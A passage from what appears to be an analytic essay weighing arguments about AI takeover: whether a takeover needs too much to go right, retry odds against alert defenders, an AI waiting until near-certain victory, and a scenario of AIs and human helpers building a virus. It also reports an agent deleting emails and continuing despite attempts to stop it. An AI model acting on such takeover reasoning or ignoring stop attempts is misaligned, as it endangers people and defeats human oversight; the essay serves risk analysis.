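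Only a sudden takeover comes close to supporting premise 1, and even then the AI needs accurate predictions mainly at a few decisive points. The table doesn't show how likely each scenario is or how much harm it would do. A worm or a breakdown could be a disaster without threatening everyone's survival, so the scenarios that require the least knowledge may tend to be less severe.

### The argument that takeover needs too much to go right

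Some sceptics argue that most possible AIs would be incapable of defeating all of humanity, even if they wanted to take over. They reason that every person has blind spots and every complex program has bugs, so an advanced AI will probably have both. They expect developers to remove the faults that affect the AI's usual work, but not the faults in skills it has never had to use, such as conquering the planet.

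These sceptics also think that a takeover plan would include steps whose results the AI could not calculate in advance. For example, it would have to run experiments to find out whether a new technology worked. Experiments take time, go wrong and leave evidence. If a takeover attempt failed, governments and companies would become more careful, and the next AI would face a harder task.

The bullseye argument is strongest against a plan with many irreversible steps and alert opponents. In the retry calculation, an agent with a 90% chance of success at each step finishes such a plan only about one time in eight. The argument is weaker against the plan in *AI 2027*, where the AI does most of its work with people's permission and attacks only once it has overwhelming power.

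Critics of the bullseye argument reply that a takeover would be more familiar to an AI than it sounds. Companies want AIs that can plan strategy, manage large organisations, persuade customers and find security flaws, and these skills would also help an AI gain power. An AI trained to run a multinational company would have practised far more of what a takeover requires than a chess program has. This argument doesn't apply to the final steps of a takeover, which would have no close equivalent in business.

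How much failed takeover attempts help defenders depends on whether defenders improve faster than AIs. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If that chance stays the same, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 64%. If every failure leads to precautions that halve the next attempt's chance, the chance that any attempt succeeds stays below 10%, however many there are. If AIs improve quickly enough to cancel out the precautions, failed attempts give the sceptics little reassurance.

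A cautious AI might also give no warning, because it would not attack until it was nearly certain to win. The sceptics answer that waiting is risky when other AIs are improving. An AI that expects a stronger rival with different goals to replace it soon may attack early, while its chances are still poor. This is a good answer if many AIs compete, but if one AI is far ahead, as in the original *AI 2027*, Lifland's view that it would lose little by waiting seems more plausible.

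Even if the bullseye argument is right about takeovers, it hardly applies to the other catastrophes in the table. A breakdown can happen without an AI aiming at anything, and people can slowly lose influence even when AIs do their assigned work well. The sceptics accept that AI could cause large amounts of death and destruction before people learned to make it safe, but they doubt that this would end in extinction or permanent enslavement.

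### The argument that a weak response could be enough

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) argues that takeover stories overestimate the defenders. Writers who want to convince sceptical readers imagine a reasonably competent civilisation, so they need an extremely capable AI to defeat it. Kendiukhov thinks an AI only slightly better than people in the relevant fields might be enough if people responded badly.

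In the scenario Kendiukhov proposes, AIs and human sympathisers develop a dangerous virus together. The work is slow and involves many experiments, and some of it is public. Some people object, but those with the power to stop it are busy, unconvinced or involved themselves. The AIs don't need to deceive anyone to get help, because some people join for money or because they believe in the AIs' goals.

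This changes the answers to several of the five questions. Opposition is weak, so the AI can survive its failures and learn from them. Human helpers supply knowledge that it lacks, as Cortés's allies did. In the retry calculation, cutting the chance that a failure ends the plan from 30% to 5% raises the agent's chance of finishing from 52% to 90%. To gain as much against the stronger defenders, it would have to raise its success rate at each step from 90% to about 98%.

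Kendiukhov cites real blunders as evidence. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the reward signal during training, so the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep until training had finished. At Meta, a director responsible for AI alignment connected an agent to a real email account. The agent began deleting messages and continued despite attempts to stop it, until the director ran to the computer and shut it down.

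These cases are good evidence that experts make careless mistakes with AI, but much weaker evidence that governments would ignore an open project to kill people. The errors were embarrassing but fairly harmless, and in both cases people could stop the system or retrain it. Someone collecting blunders would also tend to miss the occasions when precautions worked. Still, if even one country or company tolerated the project for long enough, competent authorities elsewhere might find out too late.

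A reply under the essay argues that human extinction would be much less likely without a superintelligent AI. A large disaster could kill many people but also destroy the chip factories and research laboratories that AI development depends on, which would give the survivors time to recover. This is a strong objection if the AI still needs people to run its power stations and repair its machines. In *AI 2027*, the AI spends two years building its own economy before it attacks. An AI with a poor model of what it depended on might attack before it could survive without people.
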